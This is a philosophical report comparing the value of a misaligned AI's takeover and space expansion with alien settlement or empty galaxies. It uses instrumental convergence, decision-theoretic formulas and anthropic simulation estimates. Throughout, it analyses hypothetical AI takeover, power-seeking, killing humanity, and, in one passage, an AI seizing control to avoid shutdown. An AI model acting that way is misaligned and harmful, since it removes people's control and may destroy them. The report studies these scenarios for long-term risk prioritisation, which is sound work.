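# Would a misaligned AI from Earth be worse than the aliens it displaces?

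## The question and the ideas it rests on

A galaxy 300 million light-years from Earth could end up in one of three ways. An artificial intelligence built on Earth could reach it and use its stars and planets. Aliens could get there instead, or could already be evolving there. Or it could go unused while its stars burn out over trillions of years. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about what such a system might do to people on Earth. A smaller body of work, mostly by philosophers and researchers who study the very long-term future, is about how bad it would be for the AI to have the galaxy, compared with aliens or nobody having it.

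In this report, a *misaligned AI* is one that takes lasting control of the future and pursues goals its makers would reject on reflection. Common definitions are looser. Thorstad (2026) pointed out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they would count a system as misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Such an AI might still fill a galaxy with things its makers would love. The narrower definition excludes it but does not specify what a misaligned AI does pursue, and much of the disagreement about how bad the outcome would be starts with that question.

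### Why an AI might gather resources

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard argument that even an AI with an odd goal would expand to other galaxies. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones, because matter, energy and continued existence help with nearly everything. For example, making paperclips and building hospitals both require metal.

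An agent with a modest goal may still expand into space. *The Superintelligent Will* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, then to check the check, and so on. Each round is worth less than the one before, but the agent will continue if gathering resources sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action is worth more. Impatience doesn't necessarily stop the expansion either. An agent that cares very little about what happens in 100 million years also cares very little about the resources it would use to launch a probe then, so discounting reduces the value of both the launch's benefits and those resources by about the same factor.

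Critics object that this argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, applied decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires and found some shared tendencies, including biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires unchanged. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reads Gallow as denying that power-seeking is one of these tendencies, and takes a middle position. Power is a common subgoal to some degree,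 but often nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without already knowing its goals. Knowing that power is a common subgoal is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

These objections mostly concern whether an AI would take over in the first place. An AI that had taken over would be about as close to absolute power as anything on Earth could be, which is the case where Tarsney expects the subgoal to predict most. It would also no longer have to override anyone on Earth in order to expand. Expansion therefore seems more likely than not after a takeover, but it isn't guaranteed. An AI might stay put if it had a small local goal or some scruple about whoever lives elsewhere in space. If that AI had also killed all humans, the result would be *extinction without expansion*, in which humanity ends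 and leaves nothing that spreads into space, so the region stays open to others.

### What spreading between galaxies would involve

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan for the journey. It allows for technology that does not exist yet, on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature already does and that machines can take over any task a person can perform.

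The plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power a mine, which supplies material for mirrors that orbit the sun and send power back. The added power speeds up the mining, and after 31 years the whole planet has been mined away and a swarm of collectors surrounds the sun. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes directly at each target galaxy. In the version that travels at 80% of the speed of light, a probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of which is needed to slow it down on arrival. The payload is a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from asteroid rock. It then builds another swarm and launches probes at the other stars of its new galaxy.

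Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 762 million galaxies are within range at that speed, and that sending two probes to each would use about six hours of the swarm's power. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launch would take 11,400 years. That is still much shorter than the trip, which would take a little under 400 million years for the galaxy in the example. Nobody can test any of this, but the argument requires only that some route exist. It depends mostly on machines being able to copy themselves, as bacteria and oak trees already do.

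The plan doesn't depend on who carries it out. Armstrong and Sandberg were more interested in aliens travelling to us, and in why none seem to have done so. Here, a *spacefaring civilization* is any civilization, biological or machine, that spreads between galaxies and keeps what it reaches. This includes a misaligned AI that expands. Such civilizations are often called "grabby", which in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* means expanding at a good fraction of the speed of light and visibly changing the volume they control.

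### The reachable region

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything launched today to reach. The boundary is the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today, with about 20 billion galaxies inside. Both figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, and there may be no such limit if it doesn't.

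Any estimate of the number of galaxies at stake depends on the propulsion assumed. The distance a craft can reach is proportional to the speed it maintains, so a craft that maintains half the speed of light covers half the radius it would at light speed. That is an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies by Ord's count. Armstrong and Sandberg get only 116 million for a launch at half light speed, mostly because they assume that probes coast all the way and lose speed as space expands, while Ord assumes that craft keep re-accelerating. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

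The *reachable region* is the part of the universe that something launched from Earth could reach before cosmic expansion or another civilization stops it. Other civilizations may matter more than expansion. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years before setting out would put only about one galaxy in five thousand out of reach. A galaxy as close as 300 million light-years will stay within range for many billions of years, unless another civilization is already there.

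The first civilization to reach a galaxy may well keep it. By the time a rival's probe arrives, perhaps tens of millions of years later, the occupant has had the planets of every star to build with, while the newcomer has only what it carried. Models of spacefaring civilizations commonly assume, for this sort of reason, that the border stays fixed where two of them meet. That assumption could be wrong. Easy launches also help attackers, since a neighbour with many galaxies could aim an enormous number of probes at one, and two civilizations with equally good technology might trade or merge instead. If latecomers can often seize space or bargain for it, a head start matters less than these models suggest.

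If first arrivals keep what they take, an AI from Earth can deprive others in two ways. *Displacement* is taking space or resources that another civilization would otherwise have used. *Preemption* is preventing life or a civilization from arising where it otherwise would have. The AI displaces aliens from a neighbouring galaxy if they were going to settle the example galaxy and find the AI there. It preempts a civilization if it takes apart a planet for material when the planet has only microbes, but those microbes would have evolved into a civilization in another billion years.

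### Two questions that come apart

People often merge the question of whether a takeover by a misaligned AI is worse than extinction without expansion with the question of whether the AI would use a given galaxy worse than aliens would. Even if aliens would use the galaxy much better, a takeover could still be better than extinction, because the aliens might never reach it.

Numbers make this easier to see. Say the AI would take 100 galaxies, and aliens would eventually have settled 10 of them. An empty galaxy scores 0, one with aliens scores 10, and one with the AI scores 2. The aliens do five times better with any galaxy they get. Yet extinction leads to a total of 100 and takeover to a total of 200. Now make the scores negative, so that a galaxy with aliens is worth −5 and one with the AI −2. The AI has become the better user of any given galaxy, and takeover has become the worse outcome,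 at −200 against −50, because 90 of those galaxies would otherwise have stayed empty and harmless. (The totals leave out what happens on Earth, which matters a great deal to the people on it but is small beside 100 galaxies.)

The two questions must have the same answer if aliens would settle everything the AI takes, or if the AI's galaxies are worth exactly nothing and aliens would settle at least some of them. The second case is probably why people started merging the questions, since the standard example of a misaligned AI turns everything into paperclips, which are worth about as much as empty space.

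The calculations use five quantities. Three are expected values per unit of space, with empty space at zero: *h* under an aligned human future, *a* under aliens, and *m* under a misaligned AI. The *recovered share*, *s*, is the fraction of an Earth-origin civilization's space that aliens would otherwise settle; in the example it was one tenth. The *alien success rate*, *q*, is the fraction of spacefaring alien civilizations still guided by their makers' values rather than by a misaligned AI of their own. It matters because *a* averages over both kinds, and a paperclip-making AI built by aliens is no better than one built on Earth. Neither question uses *h* directly, but it measures how much people lose by failing to reach a good future, whichever way they fail.

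None of the five is known, and even people who otherwise agree differ on *s*. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first essay in a series on this subject, quotes an exchange between two philosophers. William MacAskill suggested that it could be reasonable to put a 90% probability on aliens settling the solar systems that humans would have settled. Toby Ord, who calculated the horizon distances above, replied that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe.

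People disagree about what our own existence implies about how common civilizations are. Suppose a fair coin decided whether the universe would contain ten civilizations like ours or a thousand. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), one's existence is evidence for worlds containing more observers in one's situation, which favours the thousand by 100 to 1. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), one reasons as if drawn at random from all the actual observers in some chosen class. If that class is civilizations like ours, the odds stay even, because both universes contain such civilizations. The choice between these assumptions can greatly change estimates of how crowded the universe is.

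### The ethics behind the comparison

Most people who write about this question are *longtermists*, who think the effects of present actions on the far future deserve very great weight, perhaps more than anything else about those actions. Many also assume something close to *total utilitarianism*, the view that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over every life in any place or time. Together, these views imply that the fate of a region of 20 billion galaxies outweighs nearly every other consideration. Ord applies this reasoning to delay. Each year of waiting loses three galaxies, but that is only one part in five billion of what is within reach, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the odds of success by more than that.

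The total view also makes "value per unit of space" a sensible measure. If well-being adds up, a hundred similar galaxies are worth a hundred times as much as one. Someone who thinks the hundredth adds less than the first, because it is more of the same, would need a different calculation. Others reject the adding altogether. Thorstad mentions philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, who hold that creating happy people who would not otherwise exist does not make the world better. On that view, nothing is lost if a galaxy stays empty or if happy aliens never come to exist in it. This reasoning does not apply to aliens who already exist when the AI arrives.

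A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Strict versions hold that no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, and milder ones weigh suffering more heavily. Both make it hard for a civilization to be better than an empty galaxy. A civilization in which most lives go well and a few go terribly might have a large positive value on the total view but a negative value on a suffering-focused one, so *a* and even *h* can fall below zero.

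The AI's score then depends heavily on whether what it builds contains minds. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes MacAskill's remark that a misaligned AI whose goals involve a lot of suffering would be far worse than one that promotes something valueless. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who notes that beings whose values are unrelated to ours would tend to create less of what we value but also less of what we abhor, though DiGiovanni doubts that they would create much less of what we abhor. A galaxy of paperclips with no minds in it scores zero, which may be better than the aliens' score on a suffering-focused view. If the same AI ran its factories on vast numbers of minds that could feel pain, its galaxy could be worse than both the paperclip galaxy and the aliens'.

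## The displacement argument, premise by premise

An early version of the argument appeared as a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The author noted that some disasters would leave space open to aliens and others would not. The author imagined one technologically advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, each able to reach its own 100 and those of its neighbours. A rogue AI that took over Earth would probably also take Earth's 100 galaxies, turn them into something like paperclips and keep the neighbours out. If an engineered disease killed everyone instead, a neighbour could settle the galaxies and do something good with them, even if intelligent life never evolved on Earth again. The author concluded that people should put more effort into preventing disasters that shut aliens out than into preventing others.

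The argument requires only that the AI displace alien civilizations, not that it stop them from emerging. The example was a reply to a commenter who thought otherwise. In it, the neighbours have 100 galaxies of their own whatever happens on Earth, and they lose only the space they would have moved into.

The argument has four premises:

1. A misaligned AI from Earth would spread through space and hold what it reached.
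2. Aliens would otherwise have settled at least part of that space.
3. What the aliens did with it would have been valuable.
4. What the AI does with it is worth less.

The last premise is that the AI's use of the space is worth less than some alternative, but it doesn't specify which alternative. The right comparison depends on how much of the space the aliens would have left empty.

### Turning the premises into numbers

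The argument assumes that humans and a misaligned AI would occupy the same amount of space, which counts here as one unit. An aligned human future is worth *h*, and an AI takeover followed by expansion is worth *m*. If humans go extinct and nothing from Earth expands, aliens settle a share *s* of that space and the rest stays empty. That outcome is worth *s·a*, where *a* is the value of the whole unit if aliens settled all of it.

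Takeover therefore does *s·a − m* more harm than extinction. It is worse than extinction only if *m* is below *s·a*; it is not enough for *m* to be below *a*.

People deciding what to work on need a different comparison. Preventing a takeover replaces *m* with *h*, and preventing extinction replaces *s·a* with *h*. The value of the first relative to the second is

(*h* − *m*) / (*h* − *s·a*).

A ratio of 2 means that lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point does as much good as lowering the probability of extinction by two points. The ratio does not account for how easy either reduction would be to achieve.

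The table below sets *h* at 1, *m* at 0 and *s* at 0.64. Setting *m* at 0 means that the AI's galaxies are worth the same as empty ones. The value for *s* comes from *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019), which simulates civilizations that spread at 80% of the speed of light and keep every galaxy they reach first. That value also relies on the self-indication assumption.

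| Value of the aliens' use (*a*) | Extra harm of takeover (*s·a − m*) | Value of preventing takeover relative to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 1.07 |
| −0.5 | −0.32 | 0.76 |

The ratio drops quickly as the aliens get worse. If they do half as well as humans, most of the difference between the two disasters disappears. If they do a tenth as well, the difference is 7%, far less than anyone's uncertainty about the probabilities of the disasters. In the bottom row the aliens do harm, so leaving the space to them is worse than letting the AI have it.

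A commenter on the forum question said that preventing a takeover would be about three times as good as preventing extinction. The commenter assumed, as in the top row of the table, that the AI's use of space is no better or worse than leaving it empty and that aliens are as good as humans, but used a rounder figure of 70% for *s*. Extinction then loses the 30% that nobody else would settle, while takeover loses everything, and 1 divided by 0.3 is a little over 3. The commenter added that the ratio falls if the aliens are worse than humans or the AI's use has some value, and rises if the AI does harm. If *s* is 0.64 and aliens are as good as humans, the ratio is 1.4 for an AI worth 0.5 and 4.2 for an AI worth −0.5.

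The top row, where aliens are as good as humans, is also the most sensitive to *s*. The ratio is 2 when *s* is 0.5 and 5 when *s* is 0.8. The 100-galaxy example in effect sets *s* at 1, since a neighbour can settle everything. If the neighbours are also as good as humans, the denominator is zero, so extinction causes no loss of value outside Earth. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it has to think that aliens would leave much of space empty or use it less well, or that something other than the total matters.

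The size of the region doesn't affect the ratio. In Finnveden's simulation, a civilization from Earth gets on average only 5% of the space it could reach, because others have already taken the rest. This shrinks both disasters by the same factor.

### Finnveden's expression

Finnveden, who credits many of the ideas to Brian Tomasik's essay *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, writes the expected value of the far future as *sp(v − qa)*. Here *s* is the volume of space that Earth would get, *p* is the probability that something from Earth survives long enough to expand, *v* is the average value per unit of space if it does, and *q* is the recovered share. In this report's notation, with *V* for the volume and *s* for the recovered share, the expression becomes *Vp(v − s·a)*.

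The expression follows from the same two outcomes as before. With probability *p*, something from Earth expands and the space is worth *V·v*. With probability 1 − *p*, nothing does and the space is worth *V·s·a*. The expected value is

*V·p·v* + *V*·(1 − *p*)·*s·a* = *V·s·a* + *V·p*·(*v* − *s·a*).

The term *V·s·a* is the value aliens would create with the space if nothing ever left Earth. Human actions don't change it in this model, so Finnveden can leave it out, which gives the expression above.

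Finnveden uses it to separate two kinds of work. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war raises *p*. Aligning AI raises *v*, because an unaligned AI would probably colonise space too and lower the average. Raising *v* by one unit adds *V·p* however good the aliens are, because the same galaxies go to something from Earth either way. The value of raising *p* is *V(v − s·a)*, which shrinks as the aliens improve. Finnveden calculates that if aliens are as good as whatever comes from Earth, preventing extinction is 36% as valuable as it would be if the aliens' use of the galaxies were worth nothing. It is about 70% as valuable if they are half as good, and 1.64 times as valuable if they do as much harm as Earth does good. The 2.8 in the table is 1 divided by 36%, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

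The table assumes that people who avoid extinction go on to an aligned human future. They might instead avoid a pandemic and then lose control of an AI, which makes *v* lower than *h*. Suppose the chance of this is 20% and the AI's galaxies are worth nothing, so *v* is 0.8. If aliens are as good as humans, preventing extinction gains only 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, and preventing a takeover is worth about six times as much. If the chance of takeover were above 36%, preventing extinction would make the far future worse. If aliens are half as good as humans, the ratio is only about 2, so the striking results again depend on valuing the aliens very highly.

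Like the total view, Finnveden's expression assumes that value grows in proportion to space.

### When the AI's galaxies are worth something

Setting *m* at zero favours the argument, and some people think zero is wrong. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that AIs that drove humans to extinction could still build an intergalactic civilization in which complex life continues and perhaps flourishes. If a galaxy were worth the same positive amount under the AIs as under the aliens, takeover would be better than extinction, because the AIs would also fill the 36% of galaxies that would otherwise stay empty. With both values at 0.5, takeover is worth 0.5 and extinction 0.32.

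With *s* at 0.64, takeover is better than extinction if the AI's galaxies are worth more than 64% as much as the aliens'. Someone who values the AI's galaxies at 0.3 and the aliens' at 1 can consistently believe that an AI-run universe is much better than an empty one and that takeover is still worse than extinction, because aliens would otherwise settle most of the space.

Another commenter on the forum question suggested that the argument might work even if aliens have little in common with us. The suggestion relies on *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that in a big enough universe, many distant agents reason much as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs. If we try to prevent disasters that take space from other value systems, that is evidence that distant agents do the same, and some of the space they spare will go to civilizations that share our values. The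 argument then no longer needs the premise that nearby aliens do something valuable, but it does need a contested view in decision theory, that people should consider what their choices indicate about others as well as what they cause. It also requires enough agents to reason this way, and nobody has a good estimate of how many do.

### Would the AI expand at all?

Everything so far assumes that the AI expands and takes all the space it can. Let *k* be the average fraction of that space it actually takes and keeps, including cases where it takes none. If aliens settle a share *s* of whatever it leaves, the extra harm becomes *k*(*s·a − m*). If *k* is one half, the ratio in the top row of the table falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

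The strongest doubts about *k* on the forum came from a commenter who otherwise thought the argument was basically right. In the best-known story, a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then expands because resources are useful to it. Other accounts of AI catastrophe have no single agent with a plan, and it is hard to tell whether anything would spread through space afterward. The commenter was also wary of assigning a probability above 90% to any particular feature of a world wrecked by a technology that nobody had yet built.

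An AI could destroy humanity and then fail to survive. *Worse than an unaligned AGI* compares this possibility to human societies that ruined themselves, and treats it as worse than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips but keeps humanity's memories. The writer suggests making a dangerous AI robust enough to survive. One reader replied that they prefer the chance that some future aliens turn out to be decent and avoid being taken over by their own AI. By the formula, that reader is right whenever *s·a* is greater than *m*, and in that case making the AI more robust would be a mistake.

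Another reply is that the whole scenario is vanishingly unlikely, because an AI could scatter a few trillion copies of itself through interstellar space, and no accident or enemy could destroy them all. This is convincing for an AI that already has space industry, but less so for one that kills everyone while it still depends on people for electricity and chips. An AI capable of long-term planning would presumably wait until it no longer needed people, so the more likely cases are accidents, or people using an AI to make a weapon. Although these cases involve an AI, they count as extinction without expansion rather than as takeovers in the sense used here, because nothing gains lasting control.

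An AI that survived would have plenty of time to expand. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) guesses that AI-run industry able to maintain and extend itself beyond Earth is 50 to 200 years away. That delay is far too short to put many galaxies out of reach.

A surviving AI might also have no interest in space. The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that values untouched nature, or cares only about what happens in the solar system, and developers might build in such limits on purpose. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in reply that an AI with many goals will want more resources if even one goal remains unsatisfied. People are similar in that some of their wants can be satisfied, such as the want for oxygen, which is desperate in a diver who runs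 short but doesn't lead people to stockpile canisters at home. They still want more resources because other wants are never fully satisfied. The page adds that an AI might never be certain it had reached a goal, such as making 32 paperclips, or might want to defend something forever against aliens who could turn up millions of years later.

This reply works if nothing in the AI's goals counts against expanding. An AI that always wanted more of something, but wanted even more to leave other solar systems alone, would stay home. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough for a takeover, and they lead to different expectations about expansion. In *rapid swamping*, an AI values something so much that the amount it could realistically obtain outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Such an AI probably wants something it could keep increasing with more resources, which other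 galaxies would provide. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI gives too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, and might do it for the sake of a modest goal on Earth.

The general theory gives little guidance on which kind to expect. Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals as a random draw in which any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values shuffled among those outcomes. Developers, however, train systems to do work that people on Earth want done, rather than choosing goals at random. The resulting goals can be badly wrong and still concern things on Earth.

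Takeovers probably select for ambition, however. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* observes that an AI considering a takeover risks being destroyed in the attempt, and that the faster it could expand afterwards, the more risk it would accept. An AI with no use for galaxies has less to gain. It might still take over to avoid being shut down, but AIs that want a lot of space should be overrepresented among those that try. This is a good reason to put *k* well above one half for takeovers by a single planning agent, but a much weaker reason to do so for catastrophes in which nothing planned to take over.

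The fact that we see no AI spreading through space is weaker evidence. A forum commenter pointed out that it slightly suggests civilizations like ours don't create such AIs. But we would also see none if civilizations were rare. Ivliev describes another possible explanation from Sergey Popov, who argues that civilizations' decisions become more rational as they hand them to AI, and that expansion then loses its appeal if prestige and romance were the main reasons for it.

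Ivliev replies that a rational AI would still want backups. Let *P* be the probability in a given period of a catastrophe that destroys a civilization confined to one place, *L* the value the AI puts on surviving, and *C* the value it puts on the resources needed to send backups elsewhere. The AI should send them if *P·L* is greater than *C*. *C* would be tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which Ivliev compares to a few hours of output from a square kilometre of solar collectors in space.

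Wanting backups justifies some expansion, but much less than the displacement argument requires. If each site independently had a 50% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing every site would be about one in a thousand with ten sites and one in a million with twenty. A civilization that only wanted backups could stop long before it filled one galaxy, let alone billions. It would keep expanding only if it wanted to reduce an already tiny risk without limit, like the AI that is never certain enough.

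Ivliev also argues that it is implausible that every civilization would refuse to expand, because a single old civilization that chose to do so could seed a large region. This supports the premise about aliens better than the premise about our AI. One expanding civilization among many may be enough to fill the space, but Earth's AI is a single case and may be one that does not expand. If Popov were right about every advanced civilization, aliens would not expand either, so the AI would displace nobody and the space would be empty with or without it.

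### Would it keep what it reached?

An AI can spread without using much of what it reaches. Ivliev expects advanced civilizations to expand quietly, using small probes that lie dormant for long periods, copy themselves at a limited rate, and interfere little with living planets. A program sending one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach every star within about 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, the program would have between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

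Whether this displaces anyone depends on what the AI does when aliens arrive. If it let them use everything except its archives and telescopes, *k* would be close to zero. But a small probe in every solar system is also a good way to claim them all with few resources, since each probe could start building as soon as a rival appeared. The AI in Ivliev's model shows restraint because its goals include preserving life and observing other biospheres. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to leave most of a solar system unused.

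Aliens could also make the AI's expansion harder. *Warning aliens* proposes that people send messages into space describing the AI they might create, so that listeners might slow its spread. A radio signal would reach a galaxy 300 million light-years away at least 75 million years before a probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light. Listeners could use that time to prepare, but it shrinks to almost nothing if the probes travel nearly as fast as light. The warning also helps only where somebody is already listening and can act on it.

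The AI might prefer to trade with aliens rather than displace them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. Even as the model weakens humanity's position step by step, a patient AI can still end up paying in advance for goods it would otherwise have stolen. The model is about humans and depends on their having something worth buying, but aliens with galaxies of their own might be in a similar position. The AI would have nobody to trade with if a galaxy were empty or its intelligent species hadn't evolved yet.

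*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* gives another reason for restraint. Even a misaligned AI might avoid acts that would look bad to civilizations it meets later, because it wants peaceful coexistence or fears retaliation. The essay applies this to sparing humans, but an AI worried about its reputation might also hesitate to seize every galaxy near a neighbour. This reason applies only if the AI expects the neighbour to find out and to be strong enough for its disapproval to matter.

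Contact could go badly instead. Finnveden cites Phil Torres, who thinks most civilizations would want to attack their neighbours before their neighbours attacked them. Finnveden also cites Anders Sandberg, who suggests that a defender might be able to destroy everything worth taking, which would remove the reason to attack. An Earth-origin civilization would also create places for such conflicts by visiting space that only one other civilization would otherwise ever visit. Finnveden estimates that this space makes up about 1.7% of all the space the Earth-origin civilization could reach, a little over a third as much as the space it would reach first. An aligned human civilization would create the same contacts, so they count against takeover only if an AI would handle them worse.

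If bargaining went as well as possible, the AI would hand over all the space that aliens wanted and keep only what nobody else would have used. With *s* at 0.64, the result would be worth 0.64*a* + 0.36*m*, compared with 0.64*a* after extinction. Takeover would then be as good as extinction if the AI's galaxies were worth nothing, and better if they had any positive value. An AI that arrived hundreds of millions of years before its neighbours would have little reason to be so generous. Finnveden thinks that trading resources would probably do little to change the overall size of the future, but suggests deals about how space is used. For example, if one civilization ran experiments on minds without regard for their suffering, another could offer it something in return for using the future equivalent of anaesthetic. Such a deal could raise *m* without the AI giving up any galaxies.

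## How much of the space aliens would otherwise settle

The recovered share, *s*, depends on aliens nobody has seen, many of whom may not exist yet. The value of 0.64 in the last section came from a 2019 simulation that used an estimate of how often civilizations arise. That estimate is based on biology and astronomy, then adjusted for the facts that we exist and that no aliens seem to have come here. Most of the disagreement about *s* is over what to conclude from our existence.

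### A starting estimate

The traditional way to estimate the number of civilizations is the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets where life starts, and the fraction of those where intelligence evolves. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. In its example, the chance of a civilization around a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and would almost never be empty. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

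The real uncertainty is far wider than in this example. Life might start on nearly every suitable planet, or it might need a chemical accident so rare that it has happened only once in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. Combined with their ranges for the other factors, it gives an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in our galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before considering any evidence from observations of the sky, they estimate a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

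The 2019 simulation uses most of this starting estimate, but with a lower typical rate for the origin of life. It drops the Drake factors for how detectable civilizations are and how long they last, and adds the fraction of civilizations that eventually send probes to other galaxies.

### What our existence and the empty sky add

If intergalactic travel is possible, some aliens have had time to reach our galaxy. Let *x* be the expected number of alien civilizations that would have reached it by now under a given hypothesis about how common they are. The probability that none has arrived is then e^(−*x*). The table compares three hypotheses that start out equally probable.

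| Expected arrivals by now (*x*) | Chance that none has come | Probability after seeing an empty sky | Probability after also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | over 99.999% |
| One in a million | almost 100% | 73% | under 0.001% |

The empty sky rules out the most crowded hypothesis and has almost no effect on the others. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of civilizations like ours that it implies, which is proportional to *x*. This makes the lonely universe a million times less likely relative to the middle one. Without this adjustment, the third column still applies.

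With SIA, the weight on each hypothesis is proportional to *x*·e^(−*x*), which is greatest when *x* is 1. So SIA favours universes that are about as crowded as they can be without making an empty sky surprising. It also makes most of the biology irrelevant, because a theory on which life is a trillion times rarer starts with a trillionth of the weight, and no plausible laboratory result could make up for that. Some people think this is a good reason to reject SIA.

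Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, finds the same curve with a deliberately simple model. Its three inputs are how often a galaxy produces self-spreading technology, how fast the technology travels, and the earliest date at which it can appear. If the technology travels at a tenth of the speed of light and could first have set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched it. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

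In Kipping's model, aliens already fill 63% of the universe that SIA favours most. The resemblance to 0.64 is a coincidence, because *s* is the share of *our* prospective space that aliens would eventually take.

Few hypotheses in the model put the universe between nearly empty and nearly full. By Kipping's formula, a tenfold increase in launches takes it from half full to 99.9% full, and the starting estimate is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. So without SIA, *s* is probably close to 0 or close to 1, even if its average over all the possibilities is somewhere in the middle.

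### The simulation behind the 0.64

The simulation scatters about 100,000 points through a sphere containing roughly 400 billion galaxies, since tracking every galaxy would take too much computing. It runs from the Big Bang to about 60 billion years later, when very few new planets are forming. At each step, every unclaimed point has a small chance of producing a civilization, which then starts to spread. It then compares the aliens' arrival times with those of probes leaving Earth now. It does this 500 times for each assumed frequency of civilizations and averages the results, giving more weight to frequencies that are more likely given the empty sky and SIA.

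The work's summary rounds the resulting 64% up to 70%, which is probably where the forum commenter in the last section got that figure.

The fraction of Earth's space that aliens would otherwise settle varies a lot with how common civilizations are. At the median frequency of civilizations, Earth gets only 0.5% of the reachable region, and aliens would eventually settle almost all of that share if Earth didn't. The average fraction is lower because emptier universes, where Earth gets more space, carry more weight in it. For example, suppose two universes are equally probable. In the crowded one, Earth would get one galaxy, which aliens would otherwise settle. In the emptier one, Earth would get nine, and aliens would otherwise settle five of them. Across both universes, aliens would otherwise settle six of Earth's ten galaxies, or 60%.

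Changing the assumptions moves *s* between about 0.5 and 0.8.

| Assumption | Recovered share (*s*) |
|---|---|
| Base case | 64% |
| Probes start at 80% of light speed and never re-accelerate | 51% |
| Civilizations travel at half light speed and are visible from afar | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to arise on a planet | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to arise | 73% |
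| Earth-like planets form early and civilizations arise quickly | 49% |
| Earth-like planets form late and civilizations arise slowly | 81% |

If probes keep re-accelerating, their speed makes no difference to the share of space that aliens would otherwise settle. Faster probes could have reached us from a larger volume, so the fact that none have arrived implies that civilizations are rarer. But they would also cover more space in the future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

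The timing of planet formation matters more. If planets formed early, aliens have had a long time to get here and haven't, which suggests that there are few of them. If planets formed late, many civilizations could be appearing at about the same time as ours. SIA-style weighting favours late formation over the base case by a factor of about 7.5. Anyone who relies on the simulation should therefore probably expect *s* to be somewhat above 0.64, unless astronomers can rule out late formation.

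### An argument from arriving early

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use a different argument to conclude that the universe is crowded. They assume that evolution had to complete several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that stays habitable for 5 billion.

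Small stars can burn for trillions of years. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today, and humanity is strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that expanding aliens will soon fill the universe. A civilization like ours can only appear in space they haven't taken yet, so it would have to appear early.

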